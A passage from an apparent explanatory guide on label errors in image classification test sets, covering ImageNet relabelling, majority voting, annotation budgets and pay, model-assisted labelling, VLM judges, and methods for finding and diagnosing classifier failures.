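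- If two classes mean the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook", use either one consistently.

They then practised on deliberately difficult classes. The researchers checked the results against a fixed standard and gave anyone who fell short feedback and more practice before they started on the real images.

### Several labels, no label and "not sure"

Annotators drew a box around each object they recognised from the 1,000 classes and labelled it. One picture could have several labels, and so could one object. For example, a woollen cardigan belongs to both "cardigan" and "wool". If a picture showed nothing from the list, they chose "None of ImageNet classes". If they had any doubt, they chose "Not sure" and could name the possible classes.

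An annotator may answer "not sure" because they lack knowledge or because the picture lacks information, and the two problems need different remedies. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a snake that non-experts can hardly tell from a sidewinder. Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder". Another photograph shows white cream on someone's skin, which could be body paint or sunscreen. For this picture and a similar one, they could only make an educated guess from the surroundings, a festival in one and a beach in the other. When an annotator is unsure, someone should therefore look more closely at the image before counting it as ambiguous.

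Models helped the annotators remember the classes. A detector suggested up to five boxes per picture, and a CLIP-style model listed the 20 most likely classes with example photographs. Annotators could ignore these suggestions, but seeing them may still have influenced their answers.

### What more votes can fix

Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong or if all three are:

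P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each person is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Five votes reduce this to 0.9%.

Now suppose that everyone gets the same 4% of the questions wrong because of a shared misunderstanding, such as thinking that a scooter counts as a motorcycle. Each person also makes independent mistakes on the other questions, so their total error rate is still 10%.

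| Votes per question | All errors independent | 4% shared, the rest independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.2% |

More votes bring the error rate closer to 4% but never below it. Voting can increase errors where most people are wrong. If each person is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

Beyer and colleagues measured how well voting worked on 256 images that five computer vision experts had also labelled. With a simple majority of the five ordinary raters, 90.8% of the accepted labels were right, but the raters missed 28.2% of the labels that the experts accepted. A method by Dawid and Skene did better. It estimates each person's error rate from their disagreements with the others and gives reliable people more weight. In the simplest yes-or-no case, someone with error rate *e* gets a weight of ln((1 − e)/e). That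 is 2.9 for a person who errs 5% of the time and 0.85 for one who errs 30%, so one careful annotator can outvote three careless ones. But the method uses only the annotators' answers, so if most of them share a misunderstanding, the one person who knows better will appear unreliable.

Non-experts often share misunderstandings about wild animals. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that these animals make up more than a quarter of ImageNet, yet the dataset's builders consulted no wildlife experts. Ecologists reviewed all 269 wild-animal classes for the study and found that 11.5% were not clearly defined and 11.9% overlapped with others. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports a 12% error rate in these classes, with more than 90% of the labels wrong in some of them. Beyer and colleagues had counted the original label as a sixth vote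 for animals, reasoning that expert websites had informed it, but in the worst classes that vote was nearly always wrong.

Repeated answers from one model are even less independent than answers from several people. *Unconstrained Open Vocabulary Image Classification* (2024) describes labels based on up to five answers from GPT-4o about whether an object is present. Asking again can reduce random variation, but if the model consistently misidentifies an object, all of its answers will be wrong.

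### Settling disagreements and changing the rules

Independent votes catch slips, and discussion can expose a shared misunderstanding or a detail that only one person noticed. Vasudevan and colleagues used both. They reviewed 676 apparent mistakes, of which 221 were predictions that no earlier panel had judged. All five reviewers voted separately on these 221, then discussed every image they disagreed on. The minority could argue its case before the final vote, and a tie counted as "unclear".

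The classifier had predicted a taxi in one photograph, but only the car's yellow colour suggested one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis and found the same car model and licence plate design, so they accepted the prediction. They decided that the model was right or the label wrong in 140 of the 221 cases. Counting the first votes alone would have left out evidence that only one reviewer had seen.

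Volkov and colleagues relied less on voting. They occasionally gave the same two or three classes to several annotators, without telling them it was a test, and compared the results. Annotators who fell below the standard received feedback and reviewed their work. Most other pictures apparently had only one annotator in the main phase, so a mistake could go unnoticed until a later check.

These comparisons also showed where the rules were unclear. The team had first asked annotators to label every visible object. Some zoomed in and found car wheels and socks only a few dozen pixels wide, recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team changed the rule to include only objects that stand out when someone first sees the picture, roughly those a person notices within five seconds.

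The team also had to decide what counts as an object, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a television seen in a mirror should get a label. They kept such objects and added a tag, "rendition" for toys and drawings and "reflection" for reflections in mirrors and water. A tester can then include or exclude them without relabelling the pictures.

Each such change makes some finished labels out of date. Volkov and colleagues had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but concluded that this was impossible because annotators discover many of the problems only while labelling. They therefore started a second pass through the pictures under the final guidelines, which was still under way when they published, though they expected only minor changes. Recording which version of the guidelines each label follows would make such a pass easier, since a tester could go straight to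 the pictures that a change affects.

### How many labels were wrong

About 12% of the original labels were wrong. In 8.3% of images, annotators found at least one ImageNet class but not the one in the label. Another 3.8% contained no ImageNet class. Several labels were valid for 33.3% of the images.

These figures depend on the rules. Guo compared ReImageNet with the labels from Beyer and colleagues and found that, for 86% of images, they agreed on whether the original label was right. That is only about nine points more than expected by chance, because both accept most of the original labels. By Guo's count, ReImageNet rejects 11.1% of the original labels and the older set rejects 15.7%. Given the 86% agreement, this implies that both reject the original label for only about 6.4% of images.

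Part of the difference comes from how the older set treats undecided cases. Voting left 3,163 images (6.3%) without an accepted label, and Guo apparently counts their original labels as wrong. A failed vote can mean that the raters could not decide, whereas ReImageNet's "None" option means that an annotator found no listed object. A test set should record these outcomes separately.

### Why general models gained most

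Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 images that contain at least one ImageNet class. Under the new labels, an answer is right if it matches any of an image's valid labels. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | VLM | 72.5% | 77.6% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | VLM | 71.0% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Gemma 4 | VLM | 69.5% | 74.9% | 5.4 |
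| SigLIP 2 (giant) | matches images to phrases | 86.7% | 89.0% | 2.3 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | trained on ImageNet labels | 89.8% | 90.5% | 0.7 |
| EVA-02 | trained on ImageNet labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 0.1 |

The general VLMs gained most because they had less opportunity to learn ImageNet's labelling patterns. For example, more than three-quarters of the images labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct labels would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two leading classifiers matched it 71% of the time, so they had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. The new labels accept any of these answers, which raises the score of a model that named the monitor but not of one that had already given the original label.

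Classifiers trained on ImageNet also learn some of its errors. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, an earlier study by the same group, covered 625 classes. Its figures imply that EVA-02 gave the original label for about 61% of the images where that label was wrong but another ImageNet class was present, compared with about 38% for GPT-4o. After these labels were corrected, many EVA-02 answers that had counted as correct became errors, which cancelled its gains elsewhere.

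Some of the VLMs' gain comes from a more lenient test, since any of five answers counts as correct for an image with five valid labels. GPT-5.4 was 18.8 points behind EVA-02 on the original labels and is still 13.7 points behind on the new ones. Faulty labels therefore explain some, but not most, of the VLMs' poor results as classifiers.

### Errors in test sets derived from ImageNet

Many later test sets use ImageNet's classes with new images. Volkov and colleagues estimated their label errors without relabelling them, in four steps:

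1. Run GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 on the images and keep those for which both models give the same answer.
2. Count how often this shared answer conflicts with the test set's label.
3. Do the same on ImageNet's validation images from the same classes, using the corrected labels. Conflicts here should mostly be cases in which both models are wrong.
4. Subtract this rate from the rate in step 2 and multiply the difference by the number of images on which the models agreed.

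For ImageNet-A, the models agreed on 3,541 of the 7,500 images and conflicted with the label in 14.80% of those, compared with 2.57% on ImageNet. The estimated number of wrong labels is (0.1480 − 0.0257) × 3,541, or 433.

| Test set | Conflicts in the test set | Conflicts on ImageNet | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 of 7,500 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 of 50,889 |
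| ImageNet-V2 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 of 10,000 |
| CounterAnimal | 4.76% | 1.95% | 293 of 13,334 |
| ObjectNet | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 of 18,574 |
| ImageNet-R | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 of 30,000 |

Volkov and colleagues conclude that these sets have error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's. This comparison is easy to misread because the 2.57% is the rate of conflict with ImageNet's corrected labels, so it mainly measures the two models' shared mistakes. Guo estimates that 6.5% of ImageNet's original labels for the 200 classes in ImageNet-A are wrong. The 433 errors amount to 5.8% of ImageNet-A, so by this estimate its labels are about as reliable as ImageNet's original labels for those classes.

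The group calls its estimates lower bounds, assuming that GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 behave the same way on both sets of images. That assumption is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose builders kept only photographs that two ResNet-50 networks got wrong. A small fox in a large landscape may also lead GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 to the same wrong label. These two models agreed on 47% of ImageNet-A's images but on 68% of ImageNet-V2's, which suggests that the filtered photographs were harder for them. If they agreed on a wrong label for 9% of the images instead of 2.57%, the estimate would fall from 433 to 205.

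Images with several objects cause another problem. The corrected ImageNet labels accept any object that the annotators marked, while the derived sets mostly accept one answer. If both models name a second object that is in the image, the method counts a label error in the derived set but not in ImageNet. This probably matters little for ImageNet-A, which excludes most such images, and more for ImageNet-V2, which imitates ImageNet's original collection process.

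The method can also miss errors, because it skips the 3,959 ImageNet-A images on which the models disagreed and does not detect wrong labels that both models reproduced.

Blind labelling by Guo's volunteer provides an independent check. The volunteer could decide on 140 of 200 ImageNet-A photographs and rejected the labels of 14 of those 140, or 10%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 16%. This makes several hundred wrong labels in ImageNet-A plausible. It does not show that filtering multiplied the errors, because ImageNet's error rate of 6.5% for the same classes lies within the interval. With the 60 undecided photographs included, the error rate could be anywhere from 7%, if all their labels were right, to 37%, if all were wrong.

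### Letting models suggest labels

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* also describes a test of GPT-4o as an annotator's assistant. The team took 2,972 images for which its annotators had rejected the original label and chosen others. In a second pass, annotators saw four answers for each image, in random order and with the sources hidden: the original label, the annotators' earlier answer, and predictions from GPT-4o and SigLIP 2.

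Where GPT-4o had disagreed with the earlier human answer, annotators accepted its prediction, either alone or alongside the earlier labels, about half the time (52.6% for images with one label and 49.5% for those with several). Trained people had therefore overlooked or misjudged many objects that the model identified. But annotators did not accept the other half of its disputed answers, so copying GPT-4o's answers would have introduced many errors. These images were also unusually difficult, so the results provide little evidence about the rest.

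Volkov and colleagues concluded that people and models together label better than either alone. The case study supports this only in part, because the annotators judged their own earlier work and no outside experts checked the final labels.

Suggestions can also bias a test towards the models that made them. After the second pass, GPT-4o's accuracy on these images rose from 34% to 55%. They make up 9.5% of the images in the study, so this change alone would add about two points to GPT-4o's overall score. Some of the increase comes from correcting human errors, and some may come from annotators accepting a plausible suggestion, but the study cannot separate the two.

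This does not explain why VLMs gained from the new labels, because GPT-4o's overall gain of 6.0 points in that study came from the first pass, before annotators had seen its answers. But in ReImageNet's current second pass, annotators see suggestions from VLMs, so the influence could grow. A tester can measure it by hiding the suggestions for a random share of the images, or by including a few suggestions known to be wrong and counting how often annotators accept them.

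### Letting models judge answers

The risk is greater when a model makes the final decision. For *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025), people labelled about 104,000 sentences from image captions, most of them written by VLMs, as correct, incorrect or unknown, and qualified reviewers checked the labels. Various VLMs then rated the sentences. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random correct sentence above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%.

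Models were especially poor at finding their own errors. Llama-4 and GPT-5-mini scored about the same on captions by ShareGPT, an older model (80.8% and 81.5%), but on Llama-4's own captions, GPT-5-mini scored 73.0% and Llama-4 only 59.9%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.2% on its own captions and 76% to 87% on those of other models. This drop is weaker evidence because no other model scored much above 62% on Gemini's captions, so the errors in them were probably subtle.

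If a model labels a test set, its mistakes become reference labels. The test then favours that model, and any similar one that makes the same mistakes, over a model that answers correctly.

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 as VLM judges by adding errors to good answers, such as a mention of a statue that is not in the picture. The table gives the range of results for answers about images across these models and several prompts.

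| What the judge saw | Share of added errors missed |
|---|---|
| One answer | 25–48% |
| One answer and a correct reference | 15–22% |
| The original and the altered answer | 12–23% |

The judges had the lowest miss rates when they compared two answers, and Khan and colleagues recommend this method. But when a change was harmless and the two answers deserved equal ratings, the judges still favoured the original in about 78% to 88% of cases. A comparison may therefore reveal that an answer has changed without showing that it has become wrong. Checking a reference label is also closer to judging a single answer, since nobody yet has a correct version to compare it with. More reasoning did not reliably help, and Khan and colleagues advise adding human review where fine visual details matter.

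Newer judges still miss many label errors. Guo used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. On ImageNet images that remained after failure filtering, 86% of the labels they both rejected were wrong according to ReImageNet, and they caught 68% of all the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they both rejected only one of the 14 labels that the volunteer had rejected. Before relying on such judges, a tester has to compare their verdicts with people's on a random sample from the same test set, including labels that the judges accepted.

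## What labelling costs and how to spend a labelling budget

Human labels are still the standard for checking everything else, including model judges, and people's time costs money. The budget has to cover more than the labels in the finished test set, because annotators also look at candidates they reject, label the same image more than once and settle disagreements, and somebody has to train and supervise them.

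### What MSCOCO spent

*Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) reports how long each stage of labelling took for MSCOCO, the collection behind POPE. The collection has 328,000 photographs with 2.5 million labelled objects.

| Stage | Worker hours |
|---|---|
| Say which classes each photograph contains | about 20,000 |
| Mark every object of those classes | about 10,000 |
| Outline every object | more than 55,000 |

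That is about 16 minutes per photograph, not counting the time of the three to five people who then judged each outline. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) converts the hours into 28.8 seconds per object to name its class, 14.4 to mark it and 79.2 to outline it. Drawing a box instead of an outline would take about 7 seconds. A test that asks only whether an object is present needs just the class naming, which takes less than a quarter of the total time.

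Eight people did that first stage for every photograph, spending about 27 seconds each. To save time, they first answered for 11 broad groups, so someone who saw no animals did not have to look for cats and dogs separately. A class counted as present if any of the eight reported it. If each person had an independent 50% chance of overlooking an object, all eight would miss it once in 256 times. But under this rule, one person could also mistakenly add an object that is not there, unless a later stage removed it. This may be one reason POPE's "yes" labels, which come from MSCOCO, were wrong more often than its "no" labels.

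### Paying people to fool a model

Two sets of questions about photographs, AdVQA and AVQA, show what it costs to have people search for a model's failures. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdVQA, and *Adversarial VQA* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2021) introduced AVQA. In both projects, a worker saw a photograph, wrote a question, read the model's answer and tried another question if the answer was right. Other people then checked the questions that had apparently fooled the model.

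| | AdVQA | AVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions tried | 208,932 | about 243,000 |
| Fooled the model, according to the writer | 40.9% | 50.9% |
| Fooled the model, after checking | 36.2% | 38.1% |
| Average time per successful question | 203 seconds | 61 seconds |

The two times are not directly comparable because the projects used different photographs and models, and AVQA's writers stopped after five attempts, while AdVQA's could make ten or more. AdVQA's median was 107 seconds, so a minority of slow cases raised its average. Both projects attacked models from around 2020, and a stronger model would probably take longer to fool.

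These times leave out most of the labelling, because each finished question has answers from ten people. Assuming 20 seconds per answer, the nine extra answers to an AVQA question take three minutes, about three times as long as finding the question. Li and colleagues collected the extra answers for every question whose writer claimed success, but about a quarter of those claims were wrong, so they paid for about 12 extra answers per usable question.

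In AdVQA's screening step, two people judged whether the model's answer was wrong and whether the question made sense, and a third broke ties. If checking a question takes as long as answering one, two checks save money only when they remove more than about a fifth of the questions. AVQA's writers were wrong that often, but AdVQA's were wrong only 12% of the time. The screening may still have saved money, because judging an answer is probably quicker than writing one.

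AdVQA also shows why repeated answers are useful. Every question in it had fooled the model, yet the same model scored 13.9% on the test questions. Sheng and colleagues found that it scored only 0.18% on a sample of questions where all ten people agreed. Most of the 13.9% therefore came from questions on which people disagreed and some gave the model's answer, which nobody could have seen with only one answer per question.

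Sheng and colleagues paid for some questions they did not use. They had 75,571 confirmed questions but kept a random sample of 46,807, with one or two per photograph, partly to balance the contributions of different workers. If the discarded questions took the average time to write, workers spent about 1,600 hours on them. Limiting the number of questions per photograph during collection might have avoided much of this work.

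### A worked budget

Hendrycks and colleagues do not report the hours spent on ImageNet-A, but their dragonfly figures allow a rough estimate for a similar set of 7,500 photographs. They kept 80 of 1,452 shortlisted dragonfly photographs, or about one in 18. All the times and the other quantities in the table are assumptions.

| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing candidates | 18 per image kept, 5 seconds each | 189 |
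| Labelling kept images | 3 labels, 20 seconds each | 125 |
| Settling disputes | 10% of images, 2 people, 3 minutes each | 75 |
| Training | 6 people, 10 hours each | 60 |
| Supervision | 1 hour per 10 hours of other work | 45 |
| Total | | 494 |

The first two rows come to 314 hours, which cost about £2,800 at £9 an hour or £18,800 at an expert rate of £60. The other three rows raise these totals to about £4,400 and £29,600. A budget that covers only viewing and labelling would run out well before the test set was finished.

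The viewing time is the least certain figure. The group left out many usable dragonflies for lack of time, so the one-in-18 rate overstates how many candidates were unusable. If 400 of the 1,452 had been good enough, viewing would take 38 hours instead of 189. But 5 seconds is short for someone who has to notice objects from any of 200 classes. At 15 seconds a view and the one-in-18 rate, viewing would take 567 hours.

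Another option is a mixed team, in which non-experts could screen the candidates for about £1,700 and experts provide all three labels for £7,500. The assumed price of an ordinary label, 5p for 20 seconds, is close to the 4p per rating that Fazlija and colleagues paid in their study of altered images.

### What annotators earn

The rate a project pays for working time can be much higher than what an annotator earns per hour. For example, an annotator who is paid £9 an hour for working time but spends a third of each hour looking for tasks earns £6 an hour. If the client rejects a tenth of the work without paying for it, that falls to £5.40.

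*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2018) covers 2,676 people doing 3.8 million tasks on the marketplace that supplied workers for MSCOCO, AdVQA and AVQA. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. Workers' hourly earnings were lower because they spent time searching for tasks, doing work that clients rejected and starting tasks they never submitted.

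*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of US data workers by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the campaign group TechEquity, found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. Many of these people rate or correct the output of AI products for contractors, which is different work from labelling images, and a union survey may attract people with complaints. Comparing this survey with the earlier study therefore does not show how pay for labelling images has changed.

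The £9 an hour in the worked budget is low. The UK minimum wage for employees aged 21 and over has been £12.71 an hour since April 2026, although self-employed online workers have no right to it. At £12.71, viewing and labelling would cost about £4,000 instead of £2,800.

### How pay and rejection can affect labels

Paying per label rewards speed. At 5p a label, someone who takes 20 seconds per label earns £9 an hour and someone who takes 10 seconds earns £18, as long as nobody notices the difference in quality. An annotator who loses unpaid time elsewhere has even more reason to hurry.

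Annotators can also lose future jobs when their work is rejected. AdVQA accepted only workers with at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. A worker with 200 submitted tasks loses access after the fourth rejection. This rule keeps out careless workers, but it may also lead careful ones to avoid difficult pictures or give the answer they think the client expects. That would be especially harmful in a test set of unusual images, where "not sure" is sometimes the most useful answer.

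Paying workers a bonus when a model fails can create false failures, because a worker who marks the wrong answer as correct can make a model that answered correctly seem to fail. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), a study of questions about text, workers received $0.15 for each question that the model got wrong, and other workers checked only about 20% of the questions. AdVQA paid its bonus only after two other people had confirmed the failure. *Models in the Loop* (2021), another text study, describes checking each question three times and removing examples from workers whose questions were valid less than 80% of the time.

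Higher pay alone may not produce better labels. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) found that people paid more did more work, including in a task where they put images in order, but were no more accurate. Training seems to help more. Most MSCOCO workers at first drew only rough outlines, so Lin and colleagues added a training task for each class. Only about one person in three passed, and the outlines improved greatly. Neither study isolated the effect of unpaid time or rejections, so the argument that these cause label errors is plausible but rests mainly on reasoning about workers' incentives.

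Screening also adds to the cost of labelling if a project pays the people who fail its checks, as Fazlija and colleagues did. If it doesn't, those people aren't paid for the time they spent on the checks.

### More images or more labels per image?

A tester with a budget of 3,000 labels can label 3,000 images once or 1,000 images three times. The better choice depends on the purpose of the test and on how much each image costs before labelling.

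Consider a yes-or-no test that compares two models. They give different answers on 10% of the images, and the better model is two percentage points more accurate. Each annotator is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the model and of other annotators. Wrong labels shrink the expected difference between the models by a factor of 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of wrong labels. The difference divided by its standard error is then roughly

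z = 0.02 × (1 − 2p) × √(n / 0.10)

where *n* is the number of images. With 3,000 images labelled once, *z* is about 2.8, which is fairly clear evidence. With 1,000 images labelled three times, a majority vote reduces *p* to 2.8%, but *z* is only about 1.9. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Don't Label Twice*. For deciding which of two binary classifiers is better, they showed that it is best to collect one label each for more examples.

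That result applies to a budget that counts only labels. In the dragonfly example, finding an image takes about 91 seconds of viewing before anyone labels it, so adding images takes a lot of time. The table divides the same 314 hours in three ways. The last column assumes a model that is wrong on 5% of correctly labelled images and 5% of wrongly labelled ones.

| Labels per image | Images | Wrong labels | z | Recorded failures caused by wrong labels |
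|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,209 | 1,021 | 5.1 | 68% |
| 3 | 7,500 | 210 | 5.2 | 35% |
| 5 | 5,927 | 51 | 4.8 | 14% |

One label per image is now almost exactly as good as three for comparing the models, but much worse for studying individual failures, because two-thirds of the failures recorded with one label would be the annotators' mistakes. A tester who wants to diagnose a model is therefore better off with several labels per image, even though this leaves fewer images.

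Two people can label each image, with a third labelling it only if they disagree. This always gives the same majority answer as having three people label every image, but takes fewer labels. With a 10% error rate, the first two people disagree on 18% of yes-or-no questions, so each image needs 2.18 labels on average, and the labelling time in the worked budget falls from 125 hours to 91. AdVQA used this arrangement for its checks.

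None of this helps if annotators share a misunderstanding. According to Volkov and colleagues, a 2015 study of bird photographs found that one expert label is better than the average of ten crowd labels on fine-grained classes. At the assumed rates, ten ordinary labels cost 50p, while 20 seconds of an expert's time costs 33p. The expert is cheaper if a label takes less than 30 seconds. For a question that most people can answer, three ordinary labels at 15p are better value.

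### Defuse: one label for a whole group

Another way to save is to label many similar failures at once. Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Defuse*, group generated images that a classifier gets wrong, such as thin sixes that it mistakes for ones. They use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short list of numbers and the other turns such a list back into an image. The method works as follows:

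1. Compress each training image, change its numbers slightly at random and turn them back into an image. Keep the new image if the classifier's answer differs from the original label.
2. Group the kept images by their compressed numbers.
3. Generate ten images from each group and have five people label each one.
4. If the majority label contradicts the classifier on more than half of the ten, accept the group as a genuine weakness and give all of it the most common label.
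5. Generate 256 images from the group for further training and another 256 for testing, all with that label.

Fifty judgements thus provide labels for 512 images, whereas asking five people about every image would take 2,560 judgements. The saving is somewhat smaller in practice, because people also have to judge groups that turn out not to be weaknesses.

The group tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers and German traffic signs. The table shows accuracy before and after the further training.

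| Images | Groups | Accuracy on the groups | Accuracy on the normal test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19 | 29.1% → 96.4% | 98.3% → 99.1% |
| House numbers | 6 | 31.2% → 99.9% | 93.2% → 92.8% |
| Traffic signs | 8 | 27.8% → 85.6% | 98.7% → 97.7% |

Training on individually labelled failures raised accuracy on the groups to only 58.3% for digits and 65.4% for house numbers. But this comparison favours Defuse, because its training images came from the same groups as the test images.

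The shared label is also the main risk. One wrong decision produces 512 wrong labels, and testing cannot reveal the mistake because the test images have the same wrong label. The 99.9% after training therefore shows only that the classifier learned the assigned labels. Annotators found the grouped images harder than the others. For house numbers, an average of 66.6% of annotators chose the majority label for images inside the groups, compared with 83.2% outside. A tester could label a few more random images from each group individually and split or drop any groups that turn out to be mixed.

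The method also depends on a generator that makes recognisable pictures, and the experiments covered only digits and signs. Grouping saves repeated work, but the labellers still have to know the classes. Slack and colleagues labelled the traffic sign groups themselves because they did not expect ordinary workers to know all 43 kinds of sign.

### Adversarial distance: choosing which images to label

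A tester can also search unlabelled photographs for failures instead of generating them. Choosing the images on which the model is least confident finds many errors, but the tester could already suspect those errors from the low confidence. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) presents a way to search for errors that the model makes with high confidence.

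For each photograph, an attack that needs only the model's answers finds a small perturbation that changes the answer. The search then compares the size of this perturbation with what is normal for the model's confidence:

adversarial distance = d(x) − F(p(x))

Here *d*(*x*) is the average change per pixel, *p*(*x*) is the model's confidence, and *F* is a curve, fitted to all the photographs, that gives the usual change at that confidence. A strongly negative result means the answer is unusually easy to overturn, so annotators label those photographs first. The idea builds on Ilyas and colleagues' finding that models use faint patterns that small perturbations can reverse. A confident answer based on such patterns may be less reliable than it looks.

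Bennette and colleagues scored the search by dividing the number of errors found by the number expected from the model's confidence. If the model is 95% confident about each of 20 photographs, one error is expected, so finding four gives a score of 4.

They ran three tests, each on a classifier they had deliberately given a weakness. The first classifier, for cats and dogs, was trained without any black cats. The second, for faces, was trained on colour photographs and tested on greyscale ones. The third, for footwear, was trained for too long. They repeated the search 1,000 times for each test, each using 2,000 photographs and 50 labels.

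The search had the highest average score in all three tests. On cats and dogs, it found four times the expected number of errors after 20 labels, while the other methods found about the expected number. The first errors were mostly dogs with light fur or light backgrounds that the classifier called cats, a pattern that matched the missing black cats.

After 50 labels, however, the score had fallen to a little over 2. If the model were 95% confident about every photograph, the first 20 labels would have found four errors and the next 30 only one or two, about as many as its confidence implied. A tester should therefore stop or switch methods once new labels start finding fewer errors. Searching the least confident answers also found more errors in total, so adversarial distance is useful for finding surprising failures rather than many of them.

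The experiments assumed that every label was correct. An annotator who is wrong 5% of the time would add about one false error in the first 20 photographs to the one real error expected from the model, so even a random search would score about 2. It makes sense to get extra labels for the errors a search finds, since they are few and a wrong label is a likely cause of a confident "mistake". Measuring the model's overall accuracy still takes a separate random sample.

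### Who pays for reused labels

Reusing old labels is the cheapest option for the team that builds a test set, but it can leave other people to deal with the errors. POPE's builders, for example, reused MSCOCO's labels, and developers relied on faulty rankings before Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels. POPE has at most 6,000 different questions. If two people had each spent 10 seconds checking every question, the review would have taken about 33 hours of work and cost about £300 at £9 an hour.

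Labelling takes longer for ImageNet. If one person spends a minute on each of the 50,000 validation images, a single pass takes 833 hours, and Volkov and colleagues are already on their second. Earlier teams had done their own partial reviews, but according to Volkov and colleagues, the corrected labels from different projects are inconsistent, so a new team cannot simply combine them.

Correcting a test set's labels can also help other test sets that reuse its photographs. ImageNet-C consists of damaged copies of ImageNet's photographs, so its users can adopt most of the corrected labels without further work. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2 use ImageNet classes but new photographs, so somebody has to check their labels separately.

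Volkov and colleagues argue that noisy test sets were defensible when models were far behind people, but that ignoring the noise does increasing harm. They have published their labels, their class definitions and a tool anyone can use to suggest corrections. Test builders can make later repairs even cheaper by also publishing each annotator's answers. If a class definition changes, the next team can start by relabelling the images on which annotators disagreed about that class.

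## Turning a list of errors into a diagnosis

After checking the labels, a tester has a list of genuine mistakes but no explanation for them. To find a cause, the tester has to work out what the mistakes have in common and then show that the model fails because of it.

### Four steps from failures to a cause

Suppose an ImageNet classifier has predicted "microwave" for twelve photographs that don't show one. The numbers are invented, but the example is based on a real weakness. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which participants found that a leading classifier associated kitchen countertops with microwaves.

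1. **Group similar failures.** The tester puts the twelve photographs together and looks for similar ones that the classifier got right.
2. **Describe what they share.** All twelve show a countertop, but most also show tiled walls and some show a toaster, so there are three possible explanations. The description has to be clear enough for someone else to collect matching pictures.
3. **Predict failures on new images.** The tester collects 100 new photographs of countertops without a microwave, and 100 of kitchens with no countertop in view, before running the classifier on any of them. It answers "microwave" for 30 of the first group and 3 of the second.
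4. **Change only the suspected factor.** The tester takes the 30 new failures and uses an editing program to replace each countertop with a plain wooden table. The classifier stops answering "microwave" for 21 of them.

The third step shows that the description predicts failures, but toasters often stand on countertops and could be the real cause. The fourth step therefore replaces the countertop and leaves the toasters in place. Editing can also leave traces that change the answer, so the tester uses the same program to replace an equally large piece of wall in the same 30 photographs. If this corrects only 3 answers, editing alone explains few of the 21 corrections. In the 9 photographs still misclassified without the countertop, something else was enough to mislead the classifier.

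The tester can also try the reverse and add a countertop to pictures of other rooms. If the classifier then labels them "microwave", a countertop is enough to cause the mistake even outside a kitchen.

Many published explanations stop at the second step, including the one Hendrycks and colleagues gave for the hummingbird feeders. The study that cropped the backgrounds out of ImageNet-A reached the fourth step, and its second set of crops served the same purpose as the edited wall here.

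### Groups that arise by chance

Several programs automate the first step. They represent each test image as a list of numbers and look for regions with many errors. Yu, Zou and colleagues briefly review four of them in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (2026). Spotlight searches for a sphere that contains many failures, and Domino fits overlapping clusters that take the errors into account. PlaneSpot adds the model's predicted probability to a compressed version of each image's numbers before clustering. InfEmbed represents images by influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affected the model's output.

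A program that examines many groups of images will find some with high failure rates by chance. Suppose a model fails on 10% of all images, at random, and the program divides 1,000 images into 100 groups of ten. The chance that a particular group contains at least four failures is only 1.3%, but the chance that at least one of the 100 groups does is about 72%. A person looking at that group may well find something its images share, but new images with the same feature would still fail about 10% of the time.

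The third step therefore needs new images. If the model fails on 30 of 100 new images, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 21% to 39%, well above the usual 10%. Gao and colleagues note that chance groups are most likely on small test sets and on those where the model makes few mistakes. The images in an automatically generated group may also share nothing that a person can name, which leaves the tester with no description to check.

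### AdaVision: a person directs the search

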